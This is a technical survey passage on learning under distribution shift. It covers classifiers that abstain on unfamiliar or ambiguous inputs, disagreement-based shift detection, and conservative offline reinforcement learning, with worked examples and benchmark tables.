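The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The correct rule *f* is in the hypothesis set and fits the training data. If *h* accepted and misclassified more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, *f* would score above ε in step 3, so Rejectron would not have stopped. This argument involves no probabilities and holds for any test set, even one an adversary chose after inspecting *h*.

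The limit on refusals comes from the training inputs. Every *c* agrees with *h* on all of them, so Rejectron never refuses one. Each round also removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and *S* depends on only a limited number of hypotheses. A set that is this simple to describe and contains all *n* random draws from *P* very probably contains most other draws from *P* too. With probability at least 1 − δ, refusals on a fresh sample of *n* inputs from *P* are at most

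(1/*n*) × [(2*d*/ε) log₂(2*n*) + log₂(1/δ)]

Here *d* is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination. For straight lines in the plane, *d* is 3.

A smaller ε allows fewer errors but more rounds, and so more refusals. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error rate is at most ε and the refusal rate is at most *d*/(*n*ε), and these limits are equal when ε is √(*d*/*n*). For straight lines and δ = 0.05, each limit is then about 9.3% with 10,000 training examples and 1.1% with a million. When training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the error of an ordinary classifier shrinks much faster, in proportion to *d*/*n*.

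Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some hypothesis sets, no learner can improve on the square root except by a constant factor. Extra unlabelled test inputs don't help, because the lower bound holds even for a learner that knows *Q* exactly.

An example with one hidden positive input suggests where the square root comes from. Suppose 99% of training inputs are one common input, and the other 1% are spread evenly over 100 rare ones, exactly one of which is positive. After 10,000 training examples, about 37 of the rare inputs have not appeared. If the positive one is among them, the learner can't tell which it is. Suppose also that the test distribution *Q* consists only of the 100 rare inputs, in equal shares. Labelling all 37 "negative" gives an error rate of 1% on *Q*, and refusing all 37 means refusing 0.37% of the training distribution *P*. Both are close to √(1/10,000), which is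 1%. If the test inputs had come from *P*, the same wrong label would have given an error rate of only 0.01%.

### Ignoring the labels

Goldwasser and colleagues also present URejectron, which decides what to refuse without using the training labels. It searches for two hypotheses that agree with each other on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and refuses every input on which they disagree.

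They compare the algorithms on three groups of test inputs, using hypotheses that divide a plane with a straight line.

| Group of test inputs | Hypotheses that fit the labels | Rejectron | URejectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very far from the training data | disagree | refuses | refuses |
| 2: a dense cluster close to negative training examples | disagree | refuses | refuses |
| 3: a group away from the training data | don't disagree enough to matter | answers | refuses |

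The third group separates the two reasons for not answering, ambiguity and unfamiliarity, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the negative training examples lie between 0 and 4 and the positive ones between 6 and 10. Each hypothesis is a cut-off that labels everything on one side positive and everything on the other negative. Many test inputs lie near 5 and many near 20. Hypotheses that fit the training labels have a cut-off between 4 and 6, so they can disagree near 5, but they all label inputs near 20 positive. Rejectron therefore refuses the inputs near 5 and answers those near 20.

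URejectron can also compare a cut-off at 15 with one at 30. Both label every training input negative, but they disagree at 20, so URejectron refuses the inputs near 20 as well. This loses correct answers if those inputs belong to the positive class, but if they come from a class missing from the training labels, only URejectron avoids mislabelling them.

So URejectron is a form of novelty-based abstention, but it uses the hypothesis set instead of a distance to decide which inputs are unlike the training data. This lets it catch the second group. Those inputs lie so close to the negative examples that no single straight line separates them from the training data, but a pair of lines can enclose them. URejectron has nearly the same guarantee as Rejectron, and it works with any number of classes because it never uses the labels. However, it rejects more inputs than necessary and needs a harder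 search, over pairs of hypotheses.

### Handwritten letters

The experiments used eight lower-case letters from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 7,000 training images of each. Both test sets had 48,000 images, half of them unused images of the same lower-case letters. In the "natural" test set, the other half were capitals, which counted as the same letters. In the adversarial test set, the other half were copies of eight images, one of each letter, that the classifier got wrong. The researchers made 3,000 copies of each image and changed the brightness of one pixel in each copy by at most 4 levels out of 256.

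Goldwasser and colleagues ran only the simplest version of URejectron, which trains one model to tell training inputs from test inputs and refuses any input that model confidently identifies as a test input. With a suitable threshold, it refused few familiar letters and made few errors on either test set. They plot these results as curves and give no exact figures.

They do give figures for SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain but never sees the test inputs. On the natural test set, it refused 45.9% of images, mostly capitals, and had an error rate of 0.81%. On the adversarial one, it refused 24.0% and had an error rate of 76.8%. (That last figure is puzzling. If half the test set consists of familiar letters, on which SelectiveNet made almost no errors, the error rate among accepted images can't exceed about 66%.)

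The adversarial result is good evidence that unlabelled test inputs help against repeated mistakes. But the experiment didn't test Rejectron's search for disagreement. It used a model that separates test inputs from training inputs, which is a novelty detector trained on the test batch.

### Putting a price on abstention

PQ learning limits errors and refusals under different distributions. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead charge a fixed cost α for each abstention on the test set and 1 for each error. The learner chooses a probability *a*ᵢ of abstaining on each test input so as to minimise

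the maximum over consistent hypotheses *g* of (1/*n*) Σᵢ [α*a*ᵢ + (1 − *a*ᵢ) · 1(*g*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*(*x*ᵢ))]

The learner can compute this expression without knowing which hypothesis is correct, because the expression takes the worst case over the version space.

For example, with the whole numbers from 1 to 100, suppose α is 0.1, 20 test inputs lie between 57 and 58, and each of the other 80 is alone in its gap. If the learner answers "negative" every time, it is wrong about 20 inputs under the worst consistent hypothesis, for a loss of 0.20. Abstaining on everything, as the strict rule would, gives a loss of 0.10. Abstaining on the 20 and answering the rest gives a loss of at most 0.03, with 0.02 from the abstentions and at most 0.01 from an error. There can be at most one error because a consistent hypothesis could contradict the classifier on any of the other 80 inputs, but only on one at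 a time.

For binary classification, Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected loss is at most

α × (total variation distance between *P* and *Q*) + 2*d* log₂(3*n*)/*n*

With α = 0.1, a distance of 0.1, straight lines and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.019. If the distributions are identical, only the second term remains, which shrinks at roughly the same rate as the error in ordinary learning. The square root disappears because the penalty for abstaining now depends on the test distribution alone. In the example with the hidden positive input, the distance is 0.99, so the bound already allows for abstaining on nearly all the test inputs.

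This target is more natural for someone who knows what a referral costs. Kalai and Kanade also show that it is stronger, since their guarantee implies bounds like those for PQ learning but the reverse does not hold. Their method extends to linear regression, for which they give an efficient algorithm.

### When the search is efficient

Rejectron and the classification method of Kalai and Kanade both rely on a routine that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on any given dataset. This problem is NP-hard for many simple hypothesis sets, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) relates PQ learning to *reliable learning*, in which a learner may abstain but must almost never be wrong when it answers. According to later work, the paper showed that the two are equally hard when the training distribution can be anything.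 PQ learning is then at least as hard as a long-standing open problem that researchers widely believe is intractable, even for rules that simply require several conditions to hold at once.

Two papers from May 2026 clarify what is possible. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, assume that the training inputs follow a known and well-behaved distribution, such as random strings of bits. Their algorithm has three steps:

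1. Train a classifier *f̂* that outputs 1 or 0.
2. Look for a polynomial *p* of low degree for which the average of *f̂*(*x*)*p*(*x*) on the test inputs is much larger than the average of *f̂*(*x*)|*p*(*x*)| on the training inputs. Because *f̂*(*x*) is 0 for negative labels, only inputs labelled positive count.
3. If one exists, refuse the inputs labelled positive on which |*p*(*x*)| exceeds a suitable threshold, since this region contains many more test inputs than training inputs. Repeat, and treat the inputs labelled negative in the same way.

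This resembles a novelty detector that works separately within each predicted label. The algorithm can't require the test and training averages to match exactly. If training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and test inputs from 0 to 1, and *f̂* labels everything above zero positive, then half the training inputs are positive but all the test inputs are. Correcting this by refusing the test inputs would mean refusing half the training distribution. The algorithm therefore checks only that the test averages don't exceed a fixed multiple of the training averages.

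For the method to be efficient, every rule in the hypothesis set must lie between two low-degree polynomials whose average gap on the training distribution is small. Earlier work required the average *squared* gap to be small, which can take polynomials of much higher degree. The weaker condition leads to the first algorithm of this kind that can learn rules of the form "meet every condition on at least one of these lists" in time that isn't exponential in a power of the rule's size. On random bit strings, its running time nearly matches the known running time for learning such rules without distribution shift.

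The hospital in the scanner example could also stop using its classifier on the new images altogether. In *TDS learning*, a learner either accepts a whole test set and labels it accurately or rejects all of it, and it must accept when the distribution has not changed. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that this seemingly easier task is computationally equivalent to choosing which inputs to refuse when the training distribution is arbitrary.

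Their proof turns a rejection of the whole set into information about single inputs. If the learner rejects a test set after seeing *m* inputs, it has detected a difference between training and test data. It can therefore be used to guess whether a single input came from the training or test data, beating chance by a margin of order 1/*m*. The proof combines many such weak guesses to divide the input space into regions. The learner labels test inputs in regions where it accepts them, and refuses to label inputs in regions where nearly everything comes from the test set. In regions where nearly everything comes from the training set, the label hardly matters, because few test inputs fall there.

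Because of this equivalence, the hardness results for PQ learning also apply to rejecting whole test sets, even for linear classifiers. But Klivans and colleagues show that a learner can avoid this hardness for linear classifiers if it can query the labels of inputs it chooses before it receives the test set. It uses these labels to estimate the boundary accurately and answers only for inputs far enough from it.

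### Neural networks trained to disagree

Applying Rejectron directly to a neural network is impractical. With 50,000 training examples, the artificial dataset would contain about 2.5 billion copies of them. Like the lazy test, Rejectron would also refuse nearly everything, because a large network can fit the reversed labels too. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, address both problems. They train a second network *g* to minimise

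Σ over training examples of ℓ(*g*(*x*), *y*) + λ Σ over test inputs of ℓ̃(*g*(*x*), *f*(*x*))

Here *f* is the trained classifier and ℓ is the usual training loss. The disagreement loss ℓ̃ is lowest when *g* spreads its probability evenly over every label except the one *f* predicts. Setting λ to 1/(number of test inputs + 1) serves the same purpose as Rejectron's weight, without copying the training examples. Up to five networks are trained one after another, each to disagree with *f* on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with it.

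Networks that train for long enough learn to disagree about everything, so the test depends on how much easier it is for them to disagree about the new inputs than about familiar ones. To measure this, Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure on 100 batches of unused familiar inputs. The test raises an alarm only if the networks disagree about a larger share of the new batch than they do for 95% of the familiar batches.

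The experiments covered three data shifts that made the original classifiers less accurate: a newly collected version of CIFAR-10's test images, tumour slides from other hospitals (Camelyon17), and heart-disease records from other health systems. The table gives the share of shifted batches that each method detected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 10 inputs | CIFAR-10, 50 inputs | Slides, 10 inputs | Slides, 50 inputs | Heart, 10 inputs | Heart, 50 inputs |
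|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis variant | 5% | 4% | 16% | 89% | 11% | 66% |
| Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble | 23% | 74% | 10% | 13% | 2% | 32% |
| Networks trained to disagree | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| The same, scored by entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |

For the heart records, the two methods that train for disagreement used decision trees instead of networks. The distance score did no better than chance on the new CIFAR-10 images, which look much like the old ones, and ordinary ensembles mostly failed to detect the change of hospital. Training for disagreement did well on both. But all three changes were harmful, so this comparison doesn't show how often the test would flag a harmless one. The test also gives a result only for a whole batch, although accuracy was higher on the inputs where all the networks agreed, so the disagreements did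 tend to fall on mistakes.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a later disagreement-based monitor that doesn't need the training data once the classifier is in use. D3M is designed to ignore changes that don't reduce accuracy, and the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such changes rarely trigger false alarms. Its detection rates varied more from run to run, so it needs more careful tuning.

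In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) use the same kind of search to find a better classifier rather than to decide when to abstain. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. It makes every head fit the training labels while minimising the mutual information between the heads' predictions on unlabelled test inputs, so that one head's answer doesn't help predict another's. Rewarding disagreement instead could produce a head that uses the same feature as another but reverses its answer on every test input. A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads differ most, and the learner keeps the most accurate head.

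In one experiment, every waterbird in the training photographs was on water and every land bird was on land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to choose the better member of that ensemble raised the figure only to 36.0%, because neither member had learned to ignore the background. DivDis reached only 55.0% on the worst group in a dataset of celebrities' faces. A competing method reached 81.1% when tuned using labelled groups, but only 40.6% without them.

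D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed at about the same time, trains its models one after another. The second model fits the training data and pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs from outside the training distribution. With two classes, the penalty is

−log(*p*₁*q*₂ + *q*₁*p*₂)

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that each model gives to the two labels. If the first model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when the second does the same and 0.20 when it gives 0.1 instead. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that the largest disagreement a well-fitting second model can reach is a stand-in for the first model's unknown error, assuming that some rule is correct for both kinds of input. They also use the models together, so that conflicting predictions on an unfamiliar input show up as uncertainty.

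A later comparison, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), found that neither method is best in every case and that both depend heavily on how often the misleading feature matches the correct label in the unlabelled data. This is unsurprising given the two objectives. If border and ink conflict on every unlabelled photograph of a lesion, the two hypotheses disagree completely, which D-BAT rewards. But each answer then perfectly predicts the other, which DivDis penalises. If border and ink conflict on half the photographs, the answers are independent, which DivDis rewards, while D-BAT trains its second model to disagree on the other half too.

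### What the search requires

All these methods, like Țifrea and colleagues', need a batch of test inputs in advance, so they don't suit decisions that must be made immediately. (SeqRejectron adapts the idea to agents that act step by step.) Goldwasser and colleagues note that a late warning can still be useful, for example when a website rechecks the day's images and removes some. Rejectron also tolerates errors on a share ε of the test set, so it could let through one poisoned burrito among a thousand safe ones.

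The correct labelling rule must stay the same between training and testing. In his thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser (2023) trained a classifier to tell odd digits from even ones using only 0 to 5, then tested it on 0 to 9. The digits 6 to 9 were new to the classifier, but the rule for odd and even had not changed. If a legislature changes the definition of an illegal image, however, the old training labels may be wrong, and agreement among hypotheses that fit them will not reveal this.

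Small failures of realizability also do more harm than they do in ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best hypothesis is wrong on 1% of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors on *Q* and refusals on *P* will both stay below about 3.5%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a bound on the error on accepted test inputs. Limiting refusals to 5% multiplies the training errors in this bound by 20, so if the best hypothesis overall and the best one for the training data each have a training error of 0.1%, these two errors alone add 4 percentage points to the bound.

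Finally, the refusals may fall mainly on one group of people. A limit of 1% on refusals under *P* would let the learner refuse everyone in a group that makes up 1% of the training distribution, or a fifth of a group that makes up 5%. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on light-skinned celebrities, their test quickly flagged images of people who weren't light-skinned. The warning may be justified, but if a hospital responds by withdrawing the model, its patients could get worse care than patients elsewhere. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases and give the example of commercial face-based gender classifiers that are highly inaccurate for people with dark skin. They recommend collecting more representative data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

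## Offline reinforcement learning: staying near recorded actions or penalising disagreement

A classifier can hand a difficult input to a person, but an agent usually has to act. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, or *state*, to collect as much reward as possible over time. It normally learns by trial and error, but in *offline* reinforcement learning it has only a fixed log of what an earlier controller did and what happened next. Researchers study this setting for uses such as healthcare and driving, where a bad experiment could do serious harm.

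The log never covers every action, and designers have used versions of both rules to handle the missing ones. A *support constraint* keeps the policy to actions like those in the log, which is novelty-based abstention applied to actions. An *uncertainty penalty* lowers an action's estimated value when models fitted to the log disagree about it. This is a softer form of ambiguity-based deferral, since the agent may still choose the action if its estimated value is high enough.

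### Why unrecorded actions look too good

Most of these agents learn a value function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. Each entry in the log contains a state *s*, an action *a*, a reward *r* and the next state *s*′. Training moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, π(*s*′))

Here π(*s*′) is the action the policy would choose next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the log does not contain π(*s*′), no data have corrected its estimated value, but the formula still uses that estimate to compute *Q*(*s*, *a*).

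The policy favours the actions with the highest estimates, so the errors don't cancel out. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average. If an overestimate of this size recurs at every later step and γ is 0.99, the errors add up to about 150.

An agent that can act would try the overrated action, receive a lower reward than it expected and lower its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) showed how important this correction is in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained two agents at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same data, to control a simulated one-legged robot. Only one collected the data, and the other did much worse in every trial. When the data came from an expert controller instead, the offline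 agent soon switched to actions the expert had not taken, and failed to learn.

More data of the same kind doesn't help much. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary algorithm on larger and larger expert logs, and it still predicted far higher rewards than it earned. The same kind of algorithm often did well on logs of random behaviour, in which every action has a chance to appear.

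### Staying near recorded actions

The strictest support constraint changes the training target so that it considers only actions recorded in the next state:

*r* + γ max over recorded *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Fujimoto and colleagues prove a guarantee for worlds with finitely many states and no randomness. If the log consists of whole episodes, the resulting policy does at least as well as the logged controller from any state in the log. It can also do better by joining parts of different episodes. Suppose one episode went from A through B to a dead end, and another went from C through B to a goal. The agent can learn to go from A through B to the goal, although no episode took that route. But like the memorising learner, it never takes an action it hasn't seen in that state.

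A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities such as motor torques, so the log almost never contains the same one twice. BCQ, the practical method that Fujimoto and colleagues propose, therefore settles for similar actions:

1. Train a generative model on the log to produce actions typical of a given state.
2. Draw *n* candidate actions from it.
3. Adjust each candidate by at most Φ to raise its estimated value.
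4. Take the candidate with the highest estimated value.

With *n* = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ imitates the logged actions. As both increase, it approaches ordinary unconstrained reinforcement learning. BCQ also trains two value networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which adds a small uncertainty penalty.

Kumar and colleagues object that BCQ in effect keeps the policy close to the logged *distribution* of actions, when it only needs to stay within the *support*, meaning the actions that the logged controller had a reasonable chance of taking. If β(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the controller takes action *a* in state *s*, their condition is

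π(*a*|*s*) = 0 whenever β(*a*|*s*) < ε

For example, suppose the controller chose at random among ten actions, one with a reward of 10 and the rest with none. A policy that matches the controller's frequencies earns 1 on average, while one that only has to stay within the support can take the good action every time and earn 10. But the criticism of BCQ depends partly on its settings. BCQ takes the best of *n* candidates, so ten draws would include the good action about 65% of the time, and a hundred almost always would.

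BEAR, the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, trains a policy to maximise the lowest of several value estimates, subject to

MMD(logged actions, policy's actions) ≤ 0.05

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two samples differ, so BEAR doesn't need to know β. MMD compares distributions rather than supports, but Kumar and colleagues found that with few samples it behaves roughly like a test of support, and that using four or five samples worked slightly better than using more.

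TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu published in 2021, is simpler. It adds an imitation term to the policy's objective, so that for each logged state and action the policy maximises

λ *Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) − (π(*s*) − *a*)²

The weight λ sets how much the value estimate counts relative to imitation. The imitation term pulls the policy towards the average logged action, which may lie outside the support of the data. Suppose the drivers in a log steered left around an obstacle (−1) half the time and right (+1) the other half. The average squared difference is 1 for driving straight ahead and 2 for steering to either side. The imitation penalty is therefore smallest for driving into the obstacle, and only the value estimate can keep the policy from doing so.

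### Penalising disagreement

MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, first use the log to train several models of the environment, each of which predicts the next state and reward. The agent then practises in this simulated environment. MOPO replaces the predicted reward *r̂* with

*r̂*(*s*, *a*) − λ *u*(*s*, *a*)

where *u* stands for the models' uncertainty. In practice, each model also predicts how noisy the outcome will be, and *u* is based on the highest noise level that any of them predicts. This is only a proxy for disagreement. It can be high for an action with well-recorded but variable outcomes, which is a case of label noise, and it can be low when the models confidently predict different outcomes.

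MOReL ends a simulated episode in a halt state with a low reward if any two models' predictions of the next state differ by more than a threshold. Of these methods, it is closest to the strict rule from the deferral loop.

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, do without a model of the environment. Their first method, SAC-N, trains *N* value networks and uses the lowest estimate in the training target:

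*r* + γ min over *j* of *Q*ⱼ(*s*′, π(*s*′))

The full target also includes a bonus for varied actions. If the estimates follow a Gaussian distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation σ, the lowest is about *m* − *c*σ on average, where *c* is 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500. Adding networks therefore strengthens the penalty.

SAC-N measures how much its networks disagree about total future reward, rather than about what happens next. The networks all train towards the same target, so their estimates probably differ less than the data would allow.

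An and colleagues argue that support constraints keep the agent away from all unrecorded actions, good or bad, when it should be free to take those whose value the networks predict confidently. They note that agents that can explore often add the standard deviation to the average estimate instead of subtracting it, so that the agents try uncertain actions.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, describe both families with one formula. Let *M* be a set of environments that fit the log, and let *J*(π, *m*) be the expected reward of policy π in environment *m*. A conservative agent looks for

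max over π of min over *m* in *M* of *J*(π, *m*)

*M* is much like a version space, but it contains environments instead of labelling rules. On this view, support constraints and uncertainty penalties differ in which environments they include in *M* and how strictly they guard against the worst one. If *M* contained every environment that fits the log, any unrecorded action could lead to disaster, so the agent would take only recorded actions.

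### An action that only the penalty permits

A greenhouse example shows how the two rules can lead to opposite decisions. The agent chooses 4, 6 or 10 hours of lamplight and either 0 or 1 gram of fertiliser. The log contains only days without fertiliser, when plants grew 8 mm with 4 hours of light and 12 mm with 6. Three models fit these data. Each predicts 2 mm of growth per hour of light, but their predicted effects of a gram of fertiliser are −3, +1 and +5 mm. The constraint allows any action within 2 units of a recorded one, counting each hour or gram as one unit. The penalty scores each action by its lowest prediction, as SAC-N does with values.

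| Action | Distance to nearest recorded action | Predicted growth (mm) | Average | Lowest | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours, no fertiliser | 0 | 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 12 | allows |
| 10 hours, no fertiliser | 4 | 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 20 | **forbids** |
| 6 hours, 1 gram | 1 | 9, 13, 17 | 13 | 9 | allows |
| 10 hours, 1 gram | 4.1 | 17, 21, 25 | 21 | 17 | **forbids** |

An agent with only the constraint chooses the allowed action with the highest average, so it adds fertiliser, which the log contains no information about. An agent with only the penalty chooses 10 hours of light without fertiliser. If growth is linear, this choice is safe, because every model that fits the log predicts the same result.

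But if more than 8 hours of light scorches the plants, growth at 10 hours might be only 3 mm. All three models make the same error, so the disagreement penalty is zero. Only the constraint to stay near recorded actions would have kept the agent at 6 hours.

The models can also make the same error about an effect that the log doesn't determine. Suppose training favours small effects, and the three models predict that fertiliser changes growth by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 mm. The lowest prediction for 6 hours of light and 1 gram of fertiliser is 12.9 mm, which is higher than the recorded 12 mm. The agent therefore adds the fertiliser, although the true effect could still be −3 mm.

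An and colleagues found this problem in SAC-N. Its networks learn similar values for recorded actions, but the values may also rise in almost the same direction around those actions. They prove that when this happens, the networks barely disagree about some nearby unrecorded actions. For example, suppose ten networks estimate values for a robot with three motors, and each network's slope is scaled to 1. If the cosine of the angle between any two slopes is at least 0.99, a step of length 1 in some direction produces a standard deviation of at most about 0.05, though the real value could fall by much more.

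Their second method, EDAC, adds a training term that pushes these slopes apart. On logs of the one-legged robot, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks and EDAC fewer than 50. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the need for large ensembles as SAC-N's main drawback. But pushing the slopes apart also makes EDAC more like a novelty rule. If the slopes differ in every direction, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the distance from the recorded action, so the agent is penalised for distance even where the data would have determined the answer.

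### Scores on narrow and mixed logs

The standard benchmark, D4RL, includes logs from three simulated robots: a running half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches an expert that learned by trial and error. The table averages the 2021 results from An and colleagues over the three robots. "Imitation" copies the logged actions, the tightest possible constraint. CQL lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions without checking whether models disagree about them.

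| Log | Imitation | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 102.7 | 104.4 | 107.6 | 110.7 |
| Half-trained controller only | 56.1 | 62.8 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Half-trained controller and expert | 62.7 | 100.3 | 111.3 | 110.6 |
| Training history up to half-trained | 24.8 | 69.5 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Training history up to expert | 50.5 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 96.6 |
| Random | 2.4 | 14.0 | 27.0 | 23.4 |

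Penalising disagreement scores at most 8 points more than imitation on the narrow expert logs, where every method scores above 100, but 44 to 58 points more on the training histories, which mix good and bad behaviour. On logs from half-trained controllers, EDAC and SAC-N chose actions further from the logged ones than CQL did, so some of those unrecorded actions were worth taking.

These figures don't compare penalties with BCQ, BEAR or TD3+BC. Kumar and colleagues tested BCQ and BEAR in 2019. Their plotted curves show that BCQ did well on near-optimal logs, badly on random ones, and often no better than imitation on logs from half-trained controllers. BEAR did well on all three. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that on logs produced by a single controller, no existing offline method beat that controller.

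Penalties did less well on some small sets of human demonstrations. In another D4RL task, a simulated hand must learn to turn a pen from only 25 human demonstrations, or 5,000 steps. SAC-N scored 9.5 on it, compared with 25.8 for imitation and 52.1 for EDAC.

### What happened with a perfect model

If model-based penalties work by guarding against errors in the model, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changing nothing else. Without model uncertainty, the penalties were all zero, so every method of this type reduced to the same procedure.

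The scores collapsed. With its learned model, MOBILE, a leading penalty method, averaged 96.7 over nine D4RL logs. With the true dynamics, the average was 38.5. All three walker logs fell from 88 or more to below 8, and two of the three hopper logs lost over 80% of their scores. But the collapse wasn't universal, since two half-cheetah logs barely changed. (The paper reports exactly the same score and spread for both, so one entry may be a copying error.)

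The cause is the length of the simulated practice runs. Errors in a learned model accumulate, so these methods start each run from a logged state and stop after a small number of steps, *k*. Suppose the logged positions lie between 0 and 2, each step covers at most 1 unit, and *k* is 10. The agent can get beyond position 11 only on its last step. Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*. The training target uses their values, but the agent never takes an action from them, so nothing corrects those values. The policy then learns to move towards whichever of these states has the most overestimated value. Unrecorded actions cause the same problem, except that here the missing data are the simulated steps after the run stops.

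Two other results support this explanation. Exploiting an inaccurate model could explain the inflated values only if the simulated rewards were around 10⁸, but they stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional world with perfect dynamics, Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states in training, and this was enough for the agent to learn a successful policy.

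The penalties therefore seem to have worked largely by accident. Models of the environment disagree more about states far from the logged data, and edge-of-reach states also tend to lie there, so penalising disagreement discourages the agent from visiting them. The penalty was acting as a novelty rule, so its good scores are poor evidence that disagreement about the environment was the problem.

The experiment also shows that whether hypotheses disagree depends on which quantity they predict. With the true dynamics, each action's immediate effect was unambiguous, but the value of the final state was still completely undetermined. RAVL, the method Sims and colleagues propose, therefore penalises disagreement among value networks, as EDAC does, but trains them on the simulated runs. It averaged 93.8 with learned models and 96.0 with the true dynamics.

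Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the learned models are already very accurate on the main benchmarks. In an environment that is harder to model, errors in the learned dynamics could matter much more, and penalising them might work as intended.

### Averaging over plausible models

The study by Ni and colleagues, which they presented at a conference in 2026, questions whether penalties are necessary. Instead of guarding against the worst environment that fits the log, their agent maximises its average reward over all the plausible ones:

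max over π of the average over *m* of *J*(π, *m*)

The policy can also respond to what has happened so far in the episode, so the agent can find out which environment it is in.

They illustrate this with two slot machines. The log contains only plays of the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty on disagreement, the agent always plays the first machine because it has no data on the second. The averaging agent tries the second machine briefly and then keeps the better one. Suppose 10 plays out of 100 are enough to tell which machine is better. If the second machine pays out 10% of the time, the trial costs about 4 payouts. If it pays out 90% of the time, switching gains about 40.

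Without a penalty, however, something else has to stop values from growing too high. The practical method, NEUBAY, does this with much longer simulated runs. For a run of *H* steps, the training target is the sum of the simulated rewards and the uncorrected value at the end, with that value multiplied by γ^*H*. With γ = 0.99, the final value has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but less than 1% after 500.

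NEUBAY still uses disagreement, but to decide when to stop a simulated run. It trains 100 models and ends the run once their disagreement exceeds the highest level found on any logged step. Ni and colleagues also tried setting the limit at the 90th percentile, which made runs much shorter. The average score on 12 D4RL logs then fell from 80.1 to 22.5, with severe overestimation, which fits the edge-of-reach explanation well.

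The next table compares NEUBAY with two older penalty methods and VIPO, a 2025 penalty method with the highest average in the comparison. Scores are again averages over the three robots.

| Log | MOPO (2020) | EDAC (2021) | VIPO (2025) | NEUBAY (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained controller only | 73.3 | 86.7 | 93.6 | 79.7 |
| Half-trained controller and expert | 95.1 | 110.6 | 113.6 | 115.0 |
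| Training history up to half-trained | 87.1 | 83.1 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| Random | 25.9 | 23.4 | 32.0 | 31.9 |

NEUBAY roughly matches VIPO on three of the four kinds of log but scores well below it on the fourth, which comes from a single half-trained controller. Most of that gap comes from the hopper task, where NEUBAY scored 54.2 and VIPO scored 107.7.

Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. The narrow-coverage group includes most of the tasks in which a simulated ant must navigate a maze. NEUBAY averaged 28.8 on the maze tasks, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based alternative.

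Ni and colleagues also added penalties of different sizes to NEUBAY itself, which is a fairer test of whether penalties help. A modest penalty barely changed the average score across the 12 D4RL logs, from 80.1 to 80.4, but the largest one lowered it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between logs. A suitable penalty raised the hopper's score on the half-trained controller's log from 54.2 to 105.8, while every penalty lowered the scores in the mazes.

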